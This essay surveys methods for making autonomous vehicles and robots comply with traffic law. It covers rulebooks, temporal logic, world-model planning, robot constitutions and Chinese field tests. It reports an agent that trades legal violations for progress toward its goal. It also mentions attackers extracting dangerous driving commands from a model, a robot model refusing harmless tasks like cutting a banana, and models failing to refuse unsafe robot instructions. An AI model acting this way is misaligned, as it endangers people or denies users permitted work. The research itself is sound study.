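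This division keeps the monitor simple and keeps a record of every red light that a vehicle ignored, including the excusable cases. But the validator uses the same rules as the vehicle. If an engineer wrongly gave delivery vans the ambulance's permission, the vans would run red lights and the validator would mark those violations as excusable. Encoding the exceptions independently for the validator could catch that error. Sartor and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of exceptions and rule priorities to future work.

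Ambulances also create an exception for the car in front of them. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, rewrote the German red-light rule in temporal logic so that a car may cross the stop line to make way. Simplified, their formula is:

always (*red-light* → (*stopped-before-line* or (*priority-vehicle-behind* and *crosses-line*)))

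A runtime monitor with this formula no longer reports a driver who rolls forward to let an ambulance through. The formula also accepts a car that stays put and blocks the ambulance, because "or" makes either action sufficient. It also does not limit how far the car may go, so a driver could use the ambulance as an excuse to cross the whole intersection. To prevent both, an engineer would need to add a duty to make way and a limit on the distance.

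### Breaking the least important rule first

Exceptions help only in situations that someone foresaw. The main alternative is the rulebook, in which a higher-ranked rule prevails over a lower one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebook used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a possible trajectory violates it, and zero means full compliance. The planner of Halder and colleagues chooses the trajectory with the least serious violations, an approach called minimum-violation planning.

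Suppose that the furniture truck leaves a narrow gap inside the lane, where two movers are carrying a sofa. The planner considers three trajectories and three rules, with the most important rule on the left:

| Trajectory | Time within one metre of a person | Time across the solid line | Time stopped in the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 s | 0 s | 600 s |
| Cross the line and go round | 0 s | 6 s | 0 s |
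| Squeeze past the movers | 3 s | 0 s | 0 s |

Every trajectory breaks a rule, so a planner that treated all three rules as hard limits would find no solution. The ranked planner first compares the trajectories on distance from people and rejects squeezing past the movers. The other two are equal on that rule, so it compares them on the solid-line rule. Waiting doesn't break that rule, and crossing breaks it for six seconds, so the car waits. The planner never compares delays, so the car would wait even if the delay were ten hours instead of ten minutes, and this ranking leaves it as stuck as an unconditional ban did.

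If the engineer ranks the rule against delay above the rule against crossing the solid line, the car goes round the truck. It would also cross the line to save one second behind a cyclist, which the legislators probably did not intend. A better rulebook splits the delay rule in two, placing "do not stay blocked for more than two minutes" above the solid-line rule and "do not waste time" below it. The car then waits for two minutes and goes round. This reproduces Morignot and Nashashibi's "Nervous" label, and somebody again has to choose the number of minutes.

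Putting people first can also cause delays, though most people would accept that. Morignot and Nashashibi report that in 2011, children in the French city of La Rochelle amused themselves by stepping in front of an automated bus each time it set off. Under the ranking in the example, the bus would not be allowed to drive close to them, however long they delayed it.

Censi and colleagues do not require engineers to rank every pair of rules. If the rule on people comes first but nobody has decided whether avoiding delay matters more than staying off the solid line, the planner can still reject squeezing past the movers. But it cannot choose between waiting and crossing the line, so another part of the software, or a person, has to decide.

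Ranking rules has a different legal effect from making an exception. Manas and Paschke call it an exception when a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, and a violation when someone breaks a rule that does apply. A Queensland driver who overtakes with a clear view and enough room has broken no rule. A car that crosses the solid line because its rulebook ranks avoiding delay above obeying the line may have committed an offence, even if the manoeuvre was sensible. The company can explain its ranking to a court, but no clause in the law adopts that ranking.

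### Who chooses the order

Critics can object that the ranking gives engineers a power that belongs to legislators, since statutes seldom specify which of two duties matters more. Engineers cannot infer the order from fines either. In Queensland, stopping within a metre of a fire hydrant and stopping within three metres of a postbox carry the same maximum fine of 20 penalty units, although blocking a hydrant can lead to deaths. Collenette and colleagues found an order in the Highway Code, but it ranks sources of instructions, such as officers and signs, and does not help when two everyday rules conflict.

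One of the general principles lawyers use to resolve conflicts gives a specific rule priority over a general one, which is why permission to pass a stationary vehicle overrides the general ban on passing to the left. The principle doesn't resolve the furniture truck example, because neither the rule on solid lines nor the rule on obstructing traffic is a special case of the other. The answer may also differ between countries. Bhuiyan and colleagues criticize the rulebook of Censi and colleagues because another country would need different priorities.

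Defenders of rankings can reply that every car that resolves such conflicts has an order of priorities, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A planner with numerical penalties has one in its weights, and a learned model acquires one in training. If the ranking is written down, a regulator can read it, dispute it and demand a change. This is a strong argument for writing the order down, but it does not show that the company should choose it. A transport ministry could set the order for the few most common conflicts, such as those involving solid lines and blocked lanes, and leave the rare ones to the company.

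Henry Prakken, who studies artificial intelligence and law, analyzes Dutch traffic law in his 2017 paper *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*. As Collenette and colleagues summarize it, he considers three ways to make a car lawful: designing a system that guarantees compliance, giving the car a model of traffic that can include the rules, or training it to comply. He concludes that the rules need to be formalized, and wants the work to focus on "safe and anticipatory" driving instead of moral dilemmas, such as whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. Anticipation can also prevent conflicts between ordinary rules, since a car that notices the furniture truck from the previous corner can take another street without breaking any rule.

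## A simulated robot arm that plans under a small legal code

In the Queensland overtaking tests, a simulator gave the legal software every vehicle's exact position. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) applied the same defeasible deontic logic to a simulated robot arm that had to judge positions in its workspace from a camera. They measured how often misjudged positions led the arm to break the law. Guido Governatori worked on both projects.

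The arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. Each cell is 13.3 centimetres wide and the cube is 9. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the cell directly opposite, so the shortest route runs through the centre. The law forbids entering the centre cell unless a coloured sign permits it.

Early in each run the sign turns yellow, which means the robot must take the cube to a yellow check-in cell. If the cube gets there without passing through the centre, the sign turns green and the robot may use the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red and the robot must stop. The researchers compare the check-in to scanning a key card at a checkpoint.

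### From a camera image to a push

Suppose the cube is in the middle of the left column, its goal is the middle of the right column, and the sign does not permit entry to the centre. The software receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from the camera, along with the position of the arm but not of the cube. A neural network condenses this information into a long list of numbers.

The planner then proposes a push, such as one straight to the right. A world model, a network trained to predict how an action changes the scene, estimates the list of numbers that would describe the scene after the push.

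Small programs called probes translate the predicted list into facts for the legal program. One estimates the cube's coordinates and another the colour of the sign. Here the probes place the cube in the centre, so the predicate *in-cell(4)* is true (the researchers number the cells from 0 to 8). The legal program combines this fact with the rules and returns the verdict "forbidden", so the planner discards the push and every plan that continues from it. A push towards the upper left corner passes the same check, so the planner keeps it.

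The planner builds a tree of such plans, each up to three pushes long. It chooses the first plan it finds that reaches the goal. If none does, it chooses the one that ends closest to the goal. The arm makes only the first push of the chosen plan. Then the camera takes a new image and the process starts again.

This planner applies the ban as a static constraint, rejecting the push that would move the cube into the centre before the arm moves. A runtime monitor would report the cube's entry only after it had happened.

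### Ignoring, pricing and obeying the law

Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the robot, which they call agents. The agents differ only in what they do with the legal verdict. Each agent made 400 runs, 50 from each of the eight starting cells.

The "realistic" agent ignores the law. It reached its goal in 99.8 percent of runs and complied with the law in about 11 percent.

The "deviant" agent weighs breaking the law against getting the cube closer to the goal. It ranks plans by the cube's final distance from the goal and adds 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, for each predicted violation. If the best lawful plan leaves the cube 20 centimetres from the goal and a plan with one violation leaves it 5 centimetres away, the agent chooses the unlawful plan, because it scores 11.7 centimetres against 20. This agent reached its goal in 95.8 percent of runs but kept the cube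 out of the banned centre in only 44.8 percent.

The "social" agent discards every push that it predicts to be unlawful. It complied with the law in 64.7 percent of runs and reached its goal in 66.2 percent. The two figures are close because a violation usually ended the task, as the sign turned red at the check-in and the robot had to stop. The social agent obeyed the order to stop at all 1,311 steps where it applied, so it often failed its task because of a violation it had tried to avoid. The realistic agent, which ignored the law, never obeyed the order and almost always finished its task.

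The social agent responded to the sign. When the sign forbade moving the cube to the centre, the agent did so on 7.4 percent of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5 percent when the sign permitted it.

### Errors of a few centimetres

The robot broke the law in more than a third of its runs, even though it was designed to discard every forbidden push. The main cause was grounding errors in its camera-based estimates. When the simulator's true values replaced those estimates, the robot complied about 93 percent of the time. The difference of 28 percentage points includes both errors in reading the image and errors in predicting the effect of a push.

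Even small errors of this kind can put the cube in the wrong cell, because a cube in the middle of an outer cell is only about 2.2 centimetres from the centre cell. The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. One error in ten exceeded 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred exceeded 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell. In the worst cases, the legal program approved a push because the world model had predicted that the cube would stop in a lawful cell, but the cube stopped in the centre.

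The researchers then had the planner treat the cube as larger, with a safety margin of 4 centimetres. Compliance rose from 64.7 to 88.7 percent, closing about 85 percent of the gap to the rate achieved with perfect perception. More runs also reached the goal because fewer ended at a red sign.

A larger margin would not necessarily work better. An outer cell is only 4.3 centimetres wider than the cube. If the whole cube must also stay on the grid, any margin above 4.3 centimetres leaves no lawful position beside the centre. A shy distance causes the same problem on a narrow sidewalk. A margin of 4 centimetres also does not protect against an error of 19 centimetres. Waldner and colleagues leave the best margin and the largest errors to future work.

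Perception errors also made the robot correct violations that had not happened. One rule requires the robot to keep the cube out of the centre or, if it fails, to take the cube out again. Logicians call the second part a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty that arises when someone has broken another one. It is useful because a plain ban doesn't specify what to do after a breach. In the simulation, this obligation makes the nearest lawful cell the robot's new goal.

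The social agent's software invoked the repair duty 129 times. In 61 cases the cube was actually in the centre. In the other 68, the probes wrongly located it there, and the robot had to interrupt its task to leave a cell it had never entered. A compliance rate does not count these interruptions, because they break no law. On a street, such a detour could be dangerous as well as slow. A delivery robot whose software wrongly placed it in the roadway might back into someone behind it.

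### Four readings of one rule

The German researchers had to choose numbers for vague phrases such as "sufficient distance". "Keep the cube out of the centre cell" contains no vague word, but an engineer still has to decide what it means. The cube might be in the cell when its midpoint is inside, or when any part of it is. The ban might apply throughout a push, or only when the cube is at rest and the camera takes its next image. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings:

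| Reading of the ban | Ignores the law | Prices violations | Obeys the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| Midpoint, whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Any part of the cube, whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

For the obedient agent, compliance over the whole path falls from 94.8 to 65.5 percent when the test changes from the cube's midpoint to its whole footprint, although the robot's movements are identical. The last column also shows that in nearly 18 percent of runs, part of the cube entered the centre only during a push, between two camera images.

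The researchers rescored the same runs under each reading instead of running new ones, so the figures don't show how well a robot would comply if its planner used the looser test. The planner enforced the ban on the whole footprint, which kept the midpoint well away from the boundary. A planner that checked only the midpoint would probably pass closer to the centre cell and enter it more often.

The same question arises with the Wisconsin crossing rule, because a waiting robot's front wheels might hang over the curb while the rest of it is on the sidewalk. Legislators have little reason to think about this before somebody builds the robot. Waldner and colleagues suggest publishing each rule with the test its drafters had in mind, so that others can check the engineer's choice. This would help a court see where the robot's rule came from, although the court could still prefer another reading.

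### Adding a rule during a run

The researchers also tested whether their software could respond to a law that changes while the robot is working, which a fixed rule set cannot do. In another 400 runs, they turned the sign white at the third step and activated a new rule that required the robot to return the cube to its starting cell whenever the sign was white.

In 152 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment. In 112 of those runs, the green sign had permitted it to be there, and the change made its position unlawful. The repair duty then applied, and the cube was back in a lawful cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The cube returned to the starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

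The robot would not have sent the cube back under the original ten rules alone. The company would have had to stop the robot, install the new rule and restart it. A robot that accepts rules while it works could adopt a town's lower speed cap on the day the cap takes effect, without waiting for the next map update.

The experiment also shows that an amendment needs to include a rule for robots already in a place it makes unlawful. "Leave by the nearest lawful cell" worked on the grid, but for a delivery robot halfway across a road, turning back may be worse than continuing.

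The new rule was easy to add because the probes could already estimate the cube's position and the sign's colour. A rule about school buses would need a probe that recognizes a school bus and its signals, and an error about a real bus could endanger a child. Engineers would have to train and test that probe before the rule would be useful.

### Speed and scale

Planning each push took 12.5 seconds, about 750 times as long as the 16.6 milliseconds needed to reach a legal verdict. A delivery robot moving at 5 mph covers 28 metres in 12.5 seconds, so a street robot would need a much faster planner.

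The experiment took place entirely in simulation, with one cube and no other moving objects. The researchers locked the cube's rotation, so the probes did not have to estimate which way it was facing. They invented laws that resembled real ones, but a real traffic code would require many more facts. If software judged each of the 38 predicates in the Queensland example correctly 99 percent of the time and the errors were independent, it would get them all right 68 percent of the time. Some of those errors would change the verdict, though many would not.

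### Written rules for a general-purpose robot

Developers can give written rules to a model that already interprets images and language, instead of building a probe for every predicate. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that precedes each request to the model. The model then judges whether an instruction to the robot violates the constitution.

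The researchers generated most of the rules from pictures of homes and offices. For each picture, one model proposed a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another model added it to the image. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids robots from pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. To refine a rule, a model looked for a situation in which the rule would fail and wrote an amendment, often repeating this several times.

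The team tested the constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. In one question, someone orders a recycling robot to ignore a child beside it and crush the trash. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgments on 83.6 percent of answers with no constitution and 87.7 percent with the best one.

The improvement is small, and some of it may come from how the researchers asked the question. Without a constitution, the model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous than whether it violates a given text. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions, and choosing the best of so many on one benchmark probably overstates how much it helps.

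The written rules helped much more when the model's own judgment was unreliable. In a second test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow any constitution strictly. The score without a constitution fell to 33.6 percent, while with the best constitution it was 80.9 percent. The main result Sermanet and colleagues report, 84.3 percent, is the average of that constitution's scores in the two tests. The constitution is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and a robot would have to process all of it with every request.

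The benchmark differs from the grid experiment in two ways. It compares answers with what people consider desirable, which may not match the law. Most people, for example, would approve of driving round the furniture truck even where crossing the solid line is an offence. It also scores judgments about text and images, not a robot's movements, so a model can answer every question correctly and still control a robot that misses its target by 19 centimetres.

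Plain language does not prevent grounding errors either. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a user cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. It also refused to let someone cut an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not count the egg refusal as a clear mistake, since people disagree about it. They say their constitutions are for research only, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

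Another of their tests, closer to traffic law, used seven dangerous commands that attackers had obtained from a model acting as the driver of a car, including one to ignore a stop sign or traffic light. A second model checked each command against a constitution. It caught all seven with several of the constitutions, but it also caught all seven without one, once the researchers had asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the scene was real. Since every command was dangerous, a checker that rejected everything, and so never let the car move, would also have scored 100 percent.

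A later version of the benchmark tests rules about the robot's own body. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked them to point to the objects in an image that they could safely lift. The models broke the rules in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. The leading models did much better at identifying likely injuries from written descriptions, averaging 92.3 percent. Applying the weight rule is again a grounding problem, because a model has to estimate from a picture how heavy each object is. Further training on 200 examples gave one of Google's own models the lowest violation rate, so training can correct part of the weakness.

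Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a newer family of robot models, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), the model that plans the robot's tasks can also stop a humanoid when a person comes near and have it resume once the area is clear.

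These abilities would help a robot on a sidewalk, but a robot can have all of them and still lack the information that its permit excludes a certain street. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for checking whether deployed robots comply with rules, similarly criticizes ASIMOV-Agentic for not covering what a particular robot is authorized to do at a particular site.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection beyond the language model, including separate low-level systems that prevent collisions. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company calls an earlier version of the feature that stops the robot when people are nearby "not a guaranteed safety-rated system." The conditions of use in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) rule out safety-critical work, such as transportation.

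A model may also recognize a danger when asked about it, yet fail to refuse an unsafe order. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent language models, including Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, four unsafe instructions for a robot. On all but one of these tasks, no model refused more than 5 percent of the time. Better scores on safety questions would not establish that a model can direct a robot safely, because some benchmarks leave out the errors that affected the simulated arm. *CAPSafe* (2026), which tests safety reasoning, explicitly excludes mistakes in perception and uncertainty about how the robot will move.

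*From Words to Safety* (2025) combines written rules with conventional control. A user states a limit in ordinary language while the robot is running, and a language model converts it into one of several predefined templates. Another program locates the objects named in the limit, and a safety filter changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible to comply. If someone says "stay away from the stroller", the filter can enforce a distance without using the language model to evaluate each movement. The system still has to find the stroller, and someone has to choose the distance.

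## Twenty automated vehicles checked against Chinese traffic law

In a preprint published in April 2026, Jian and colleagues reported that most of the 20 real vehicles they checked at a national automated driving competition in China broke the country's traffic law. The vehicles came from leading research institutions, not from commercial fleets such as robotaxi services.

### Real roads with virtual traffic

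The vehicles drove on real roads, but the traffic around them was simulated. For example, a simulated car might pull out in front of a vehicle when it reached a certain point. A collision with a simulated car hurts nobody, so this method allows tests that would be too dangerous with real traffic.

A computer in each vehicle's trunk received data on the movements of the vehicle and the virtual traffic and compared them with the legal requirements for the situation. Experts checked and confirmed the results of this runtime monitor.

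More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic going straight on at junctions without signals, and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Seventeen made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines, changing lanes over solid white lines and driving for a long time astride a dashed line.

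The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, using city situations in which human drivers often offend, so these rates do not show how often such vehicles break the law in ordinary traffic. The 85 percent also includes any system that made even one illegal manoeuvre. If each scenario gave a vehicle an independent 12 percent chance of crossing a line illegally, about 85 percent of vehicles would do so at least once in 15 scenarios. Human drivers would have to take the same course to show whether they would do better.

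One of the two corresponding authors works for Optixway AI, a Florida company. The preprint presents the monitor and the method behind it as useful to developers and regulators, so a high violation rate also strengthens the case for the authors' own work.

### A fire engine as a moving box

Jian and colleagues suspect that many driving systems represent other road users mainly as physical objects. Such software draws a box around a fire engine and estimates its speed, but does not record that the fire engine has right of way. The planner then only avoids hitting it, as it would any other truck. If a car is waiting at a red light and a fire engine stops behind it with its siren on, neither vehicle is moving, so a planner that only avoids collisions would not make way. Such a planner may also not yield to a pedestrian waiting at the edge of a crosswalk, because the pedestrian is standing still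 outside the car's path.

The researchers attribute such failures to training. A model trained on recorded driving learns what traffic usually looks like, but its training doesn't require it to learn who has priority. The recordings also probably include few fire engines with their sirens on.

The field test is consistent with this diagnosis but cannot confirm it, because the monitor recorded how the vehicles moved, not how their software represented traffic. A system may have recognized that another vehicle had priority but miscalculated that vehicle's speed. Another possible explanation is that the traffic was virtual. A virtual fire engine has no siren or flashing lights for a car's sensors to detect, so the car's software has only the data sent by the test equipment. If the data described the fire engine only as a large vehicle, the software could not have determined that it should yield.

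The diagnosis is less convincing for the lane markings. Obeying a double yellow line doesn't require a system to represent right of way, and an engineer can make the line a hard limit, as Gerdes and Thornton explained. The systems may have penalized crossing the markings rather than forbidding it, or a virtual car may have blocked the lane as the furniture truck did. Chinese traffic law was also available in a form that a computer can check. *FixDrive* (2025), a project on repairing faulty driving in simulation, uses existing translations of Chinese and Singaporean traffic law into a language based on temporal logic.

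A simulation offers more direct evidence about learned driving. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate a program that drove a car in the CARLA simulator, using about 20,000 images, each paired with the program's steering and throttle. They tested the model on about 3,600 other images, with three checks based on the UK Highway Code: driving at a suitable speed, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. The model passed 92.9 percent of the checks overall but failed the give-way check every time that check applied.

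The researchers then trained the model further with rewards. For each scene, they sampled four possible actions and calculated where each would take the car. An action gained points for satisfying the rules and lost points for breaking them or for driving differently from the program. The best version passed 97.6 percent of the checks, including every give-way check.

The original failure does not prove that a model can't learn to give way from examples. Dagda and colleagues acknowledge that the program the model imitated did not always follow the rules, and they say this is why the model met the speed rule only 43.6 percent of the time on icy roads. It is also unclear how much the give-way reward contributed. When the researchers removed it, give-way violations rose from zero to 6.1 percent, but removing the speed reward instead raised them to 5.4 percent, and removing the distance reward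 raised them to 4.4 percent.

Even a successful reward does not create a static constraint, because it only makes lawful actions more likely.

Jian and colleagues' results show why giving the models a knowledge exam, like the one human drivers must pass, would not be enough. The language model they used did well on driving licence questions that closely followed the legal text, but poorly when it had to work out what the law required in a particular traffic situation. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in 14 models that interpret both images and text. Their multiple-choice questions covered the rules of five countries. The models did worse as the questions combined more rules, and had particular trouble when one rule required an action that another prohibited. Thirty human drivers answered more than 98 percent of a sample of the questions correctly.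 Several of the researchers worked at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### From legal text to duties and bans

As a remedy, Jian and colleagues propose giving the car a list of what the law requires and prohibits in its current situation. They divided four national traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation. They then described each provision with labels from a hierarchy of 227, in which "T-intersection" comes under "intersection", which comes under "road".

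To automate the labelling, the researchers ask a language model whether each provision describes a scenario that includes each label. The full set requires about 70,000 of these yes-or-no questions. Each question comes with a short learned code for the label, as long as 20 word fragments. The researchers adjusted these codes, without changing the model, until its answers matched the labels people had chosen as closely as possible. A single code shared by all the labels worked very badly, so each label needs its own.

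When the car enters a new situation, the software lists the labels that describe the situation and the broader labels above them. It retrieves a provision only if all of the provision's labels are on the list. A provision labelled "urban road" and "work zone" would apply to roadworks in a city, whatever the weather, but not to roadworks on a motorway.

A language model then sorts the retrieved provisions into duties and bans by looking for words such as "should" and "not allowed", and extracts the behaviour each one concerns. For a work zone, the result might be a duty to slow down and a ban on parking.

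A label added by mistake makes a provision apply less often, because the situation has to match that label too. If a provision on red lights wrongly carried the label "intersection", an error that untrained models often made, the software would not retrieve it at a signal-controlled crosswalk between two intersections, and the car would have no rule against driving through the red light. A missing label makes a provision apply too widely.

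The researchers also attached legal duties and bans to a map of more than 1,500 kilometres of road in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. They have tried the map in a traffic simulation.

### What the scores mean for a fixed limit

Jian and colleagues tested the method on 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios, many from dangerous moments caught on video. They divided these into 104,608 shorter units, which had only 896 different combinations of labels. People worked out the duties and bans for each combination, and the researchers compared these people's answers with the software's lists.

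| Task | Best alternative (F1) | New method (F1) | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to labels | 0.513 | 0.804 | 29.1 | 57% |
| Deriving duties | 0.364 | 0.733 | 36.9 | 101% |
| Deriving bans | 0.390 | 0.772 | 38.2 | 98% |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the software misses correct answers or adds wrong ones. The preprint's headline gains of 29.1, 36.9 and 38.2 percent are in percentage points, although it calls the last two "relative". The actual relative gains are larger, since the scores for duties and bans roughly doubled.

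For duties and bans, this score measures how many words the software's list shares with the human one, which makes it a weak test of legal accuracy. "Stop after the crosswalk" shares three of its four words with "stop before the crosswalk" and would score 0.75, slightly above the method's average for duties. "Give way to people on foot" would score only 0.22 against "yield to pedestrians", although they mean the same thing. The method scored 0.590 for duties and 0.695 for bans on another measure, which compares meanings instead of exact words.

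A score of 0.733 therefore means that the software's lists often differ from the human ones, not that 27 percent of the duties are wrong. Even one difference can matter when the list acts as a fixed limit on the planner. If the list omits the ban on crossing a solid line, the planner may cross one whenever that saves time. If it includes a ban that is not in the law, the planner may find no permitted way past a parked truck. The error would also recur whenever the same combination of labels came up, and each combination represents 117 units on average in the test data.

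The same repetition makes errors quicker to correct. A lawyer could review all 896 combinations in about 150 hours, at ten minutes each. A developer could then build in the corrected lists with much more confidence, although a new city might bring new combinations. Without such a review, the method is better suited to drafting rules or flagging possible violations for a person to examine. The monitor at the competition had an easier task because it dealt with only 15 prepared scenarios.

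### Translating court decisions on the solid white line

German court decisions have produced many rules about solid white lines. Drivers may cross a solid line that marks the edge of the roadway, but if it is on the left edge, they may not cross it to park on the verge. They also may not cross a solid line to identify someone whose offence caused no harm. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 of these rules and uses a language model to translate them into Prolog, the logic-based language that RoTRA also uses.

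The model was instructed to work in four stages. One of the rules forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. The model first identifies the driver, the action and the ban, along with unstated facts, such as that the road has at least two lanes. It then describes the scene in ordinary language, turns the description into Prolog conditions, and presents the code in a standard format with an explanation. The resulting rule bans overtaking in the oncoming lane but does not ban overtaking within the driver's own lane.

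Human assessors judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, got 12 right when the researchers gave it 19 worked examples instead of the four stages, and 11 when they also reworded the rules in a more regular form of English. The four-stage method's lead may be partly luck, because its results differed from those of worked examples alone on only five rules, of which it got four right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur three times in eight.

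Some correct translations would still be of little use to a planner. The assessors accepted the translation of a rule that drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", although nobody had defined those cases. Zin and colleagues note that the model often kept vague terms as predicates, such as one for a safe distance, without giving a number. It also handled time poorly and tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a plain ban. Prolog, unlike temporal logic, has no built-in operator for "until". The translations captured many exceptions but did not consistently specify which rule prevails when two conflict.

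Wan, Wang and colleagues in China have also worked on checking translations after they are written. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (2024), they warn that legal language often contains hidden assumptions. They translate traffic rules into temporal logic and then combine two checks. Equivalence verification tests whether two formal descriptions always agree, and model checking searches a system's possible states for one that breaks a requirement. The researchers report that simulators and driving software can easily use the resulting rules. As with the Isabelle proof, however, a rule can pass these checks even if its translator misread the statute.

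### Thresholds taken from human drivers

The German researchers mostly used physics to put a number on a vague phrase. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) instead used recordings of Chinese drivers for an earlier onboard monitor, described in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*. One of them, Hong Wang of Tsinghua University, also worked on the competition study. The team analysed a chapter of Chinese traffic regulations with 49 articles, 25 of which concern how motor vehicles drive. They divided those 25 into 93 narrower rules and chose six representative provisions for testing.

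To decide when one vehicle illegally impedes another, they used two principles: there should be no crash, and the other vehicle should not have to change its behaviour. They treated braking harder than 0.7 m/s² as such a change. From the recordings they then derived the distance that a driver changing lanes must leave to the vehicle behind in the new lane:

d = 13.6 − 3.4 · Δv

Here d is the distance in metres, from 0 to 50, and Δv is the speed of the vehicle changing lanes minus the speed of the vehicle behind, in metres per second. If the vehicle behind is 5 m/s faster, the driver must leave 30.6 metres.

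Drivers differ so much that no threshold cleanly separates lawful from unlawful lane changes. At the setting the researchers chose, the formula missed 8 violations and wrongly flagged 160 lane changes, a false-positive rate of 24 percent. That is high for a monitor meant to support government enforcement. For left turns across oncoming traffic, they chose a minimum time gap of 3.4 seconds, which wrongly flagged 9 turns and missed 42 violations.

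In recordings of human drivers, the monitor found most violations where the law already gives a number. About 95 percent of the highway vehicles it checked broke the speed rule, and 84 percent followed too closely. Yu and colleagues attribute this largely to congestion. One of their rules sets a minimum of 100 km/h in the left lane of certain highways, and another requires a gap of at least 50 metres. One driver was driving at 55.5 km/h, less than 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If an engineer made the minimum speed a hard constraint, the planner would have no lawful way to move in a traffic jam.

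The vaguer rules produced far fewer violations. Only 4 percent of vehicles spent too long on a lane line, and fewer than 2 percent broke the right-of-way rule. These figures are low partly because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They allowed six seconds on a lane line because 99 percent of the lane changes they measured took no longer. Most drivers will comply with a threshold based on what most drivers do, even if the majority has a bad habit.

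Yu and colleagues argue that drivers would find it hard to accept penalties based on limits stricter than the ones most people keep to. That is a reasonable argument about fines for human drivers, but it is weaker for automated vehicles, because developers can program them to leave a larger gap than most people do.

The team also installed the monitor in an automated truck and staged three violations at a test site in Shandong. The truck followed another vehicle too closely, cut in front of one, and stayed on a lane line. The monitor detected all three and took about 1.3 milliseconds per calculation. It could not have prevented the third, because it reported the violation only after the truck had been on the line for six seconds.

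This monitor gets its information about surrounding vehicles from the truck's own driving system, so if the truck's sensors fail to detect the car in front, the monitor has no gap to measure and reports no violation. At the competition, the monitor received the movements of the virtual traffic directly.

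## How strictly to obey: Tesla's rolling stops and what lawmakers require

A stop sign rule is easier to formalize than "sufficient distance", because a car has either come to a standstill or it hasn't. Human drivers often roll through stop signs anyway. In October 2020 Tesla released software designed to do the same, and in January 2022, after two meetings with the federal safety regulator, it recalled 53,822 cars to remove the function. Tesla's engineers could easily have programmed the cars to stop fully, so the dispute was about whether a machine should follow the rule to the letter.

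### Seven conditions for not stopping

The function belonged to Full Self-Driving (Beta), or FSD, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. It worked only at all-way stops, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could go through without stopping if:

- the driver had enabled the function in the settings
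- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph
- the software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists
- the car had sufficient visibility on its approach
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The 5.6 mph limit is almost exactly 2.5 metres per second, so an engineer probably picked a round number in metric units.

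Like Queensland's overtaking rule, this is a general duty with an exception that overrides it, but Tesla wrote the exception for itself, while legislators wrote Queensland's. Tesla's exception was also open-textured. Somebody at Tesla had to decide which pedestrians were "relevant" and how much visibility was "sufficient", and the report gives no threshold for either.

Rolling through the stop saved the driver very little time. A car that brakes from 2.5 metres per second to a standstill and then returns to that speed, both at 1.5 m/s², loses about 1.7 seconds compared with one that keeps rolling, plus any time it spends stopped at the line.

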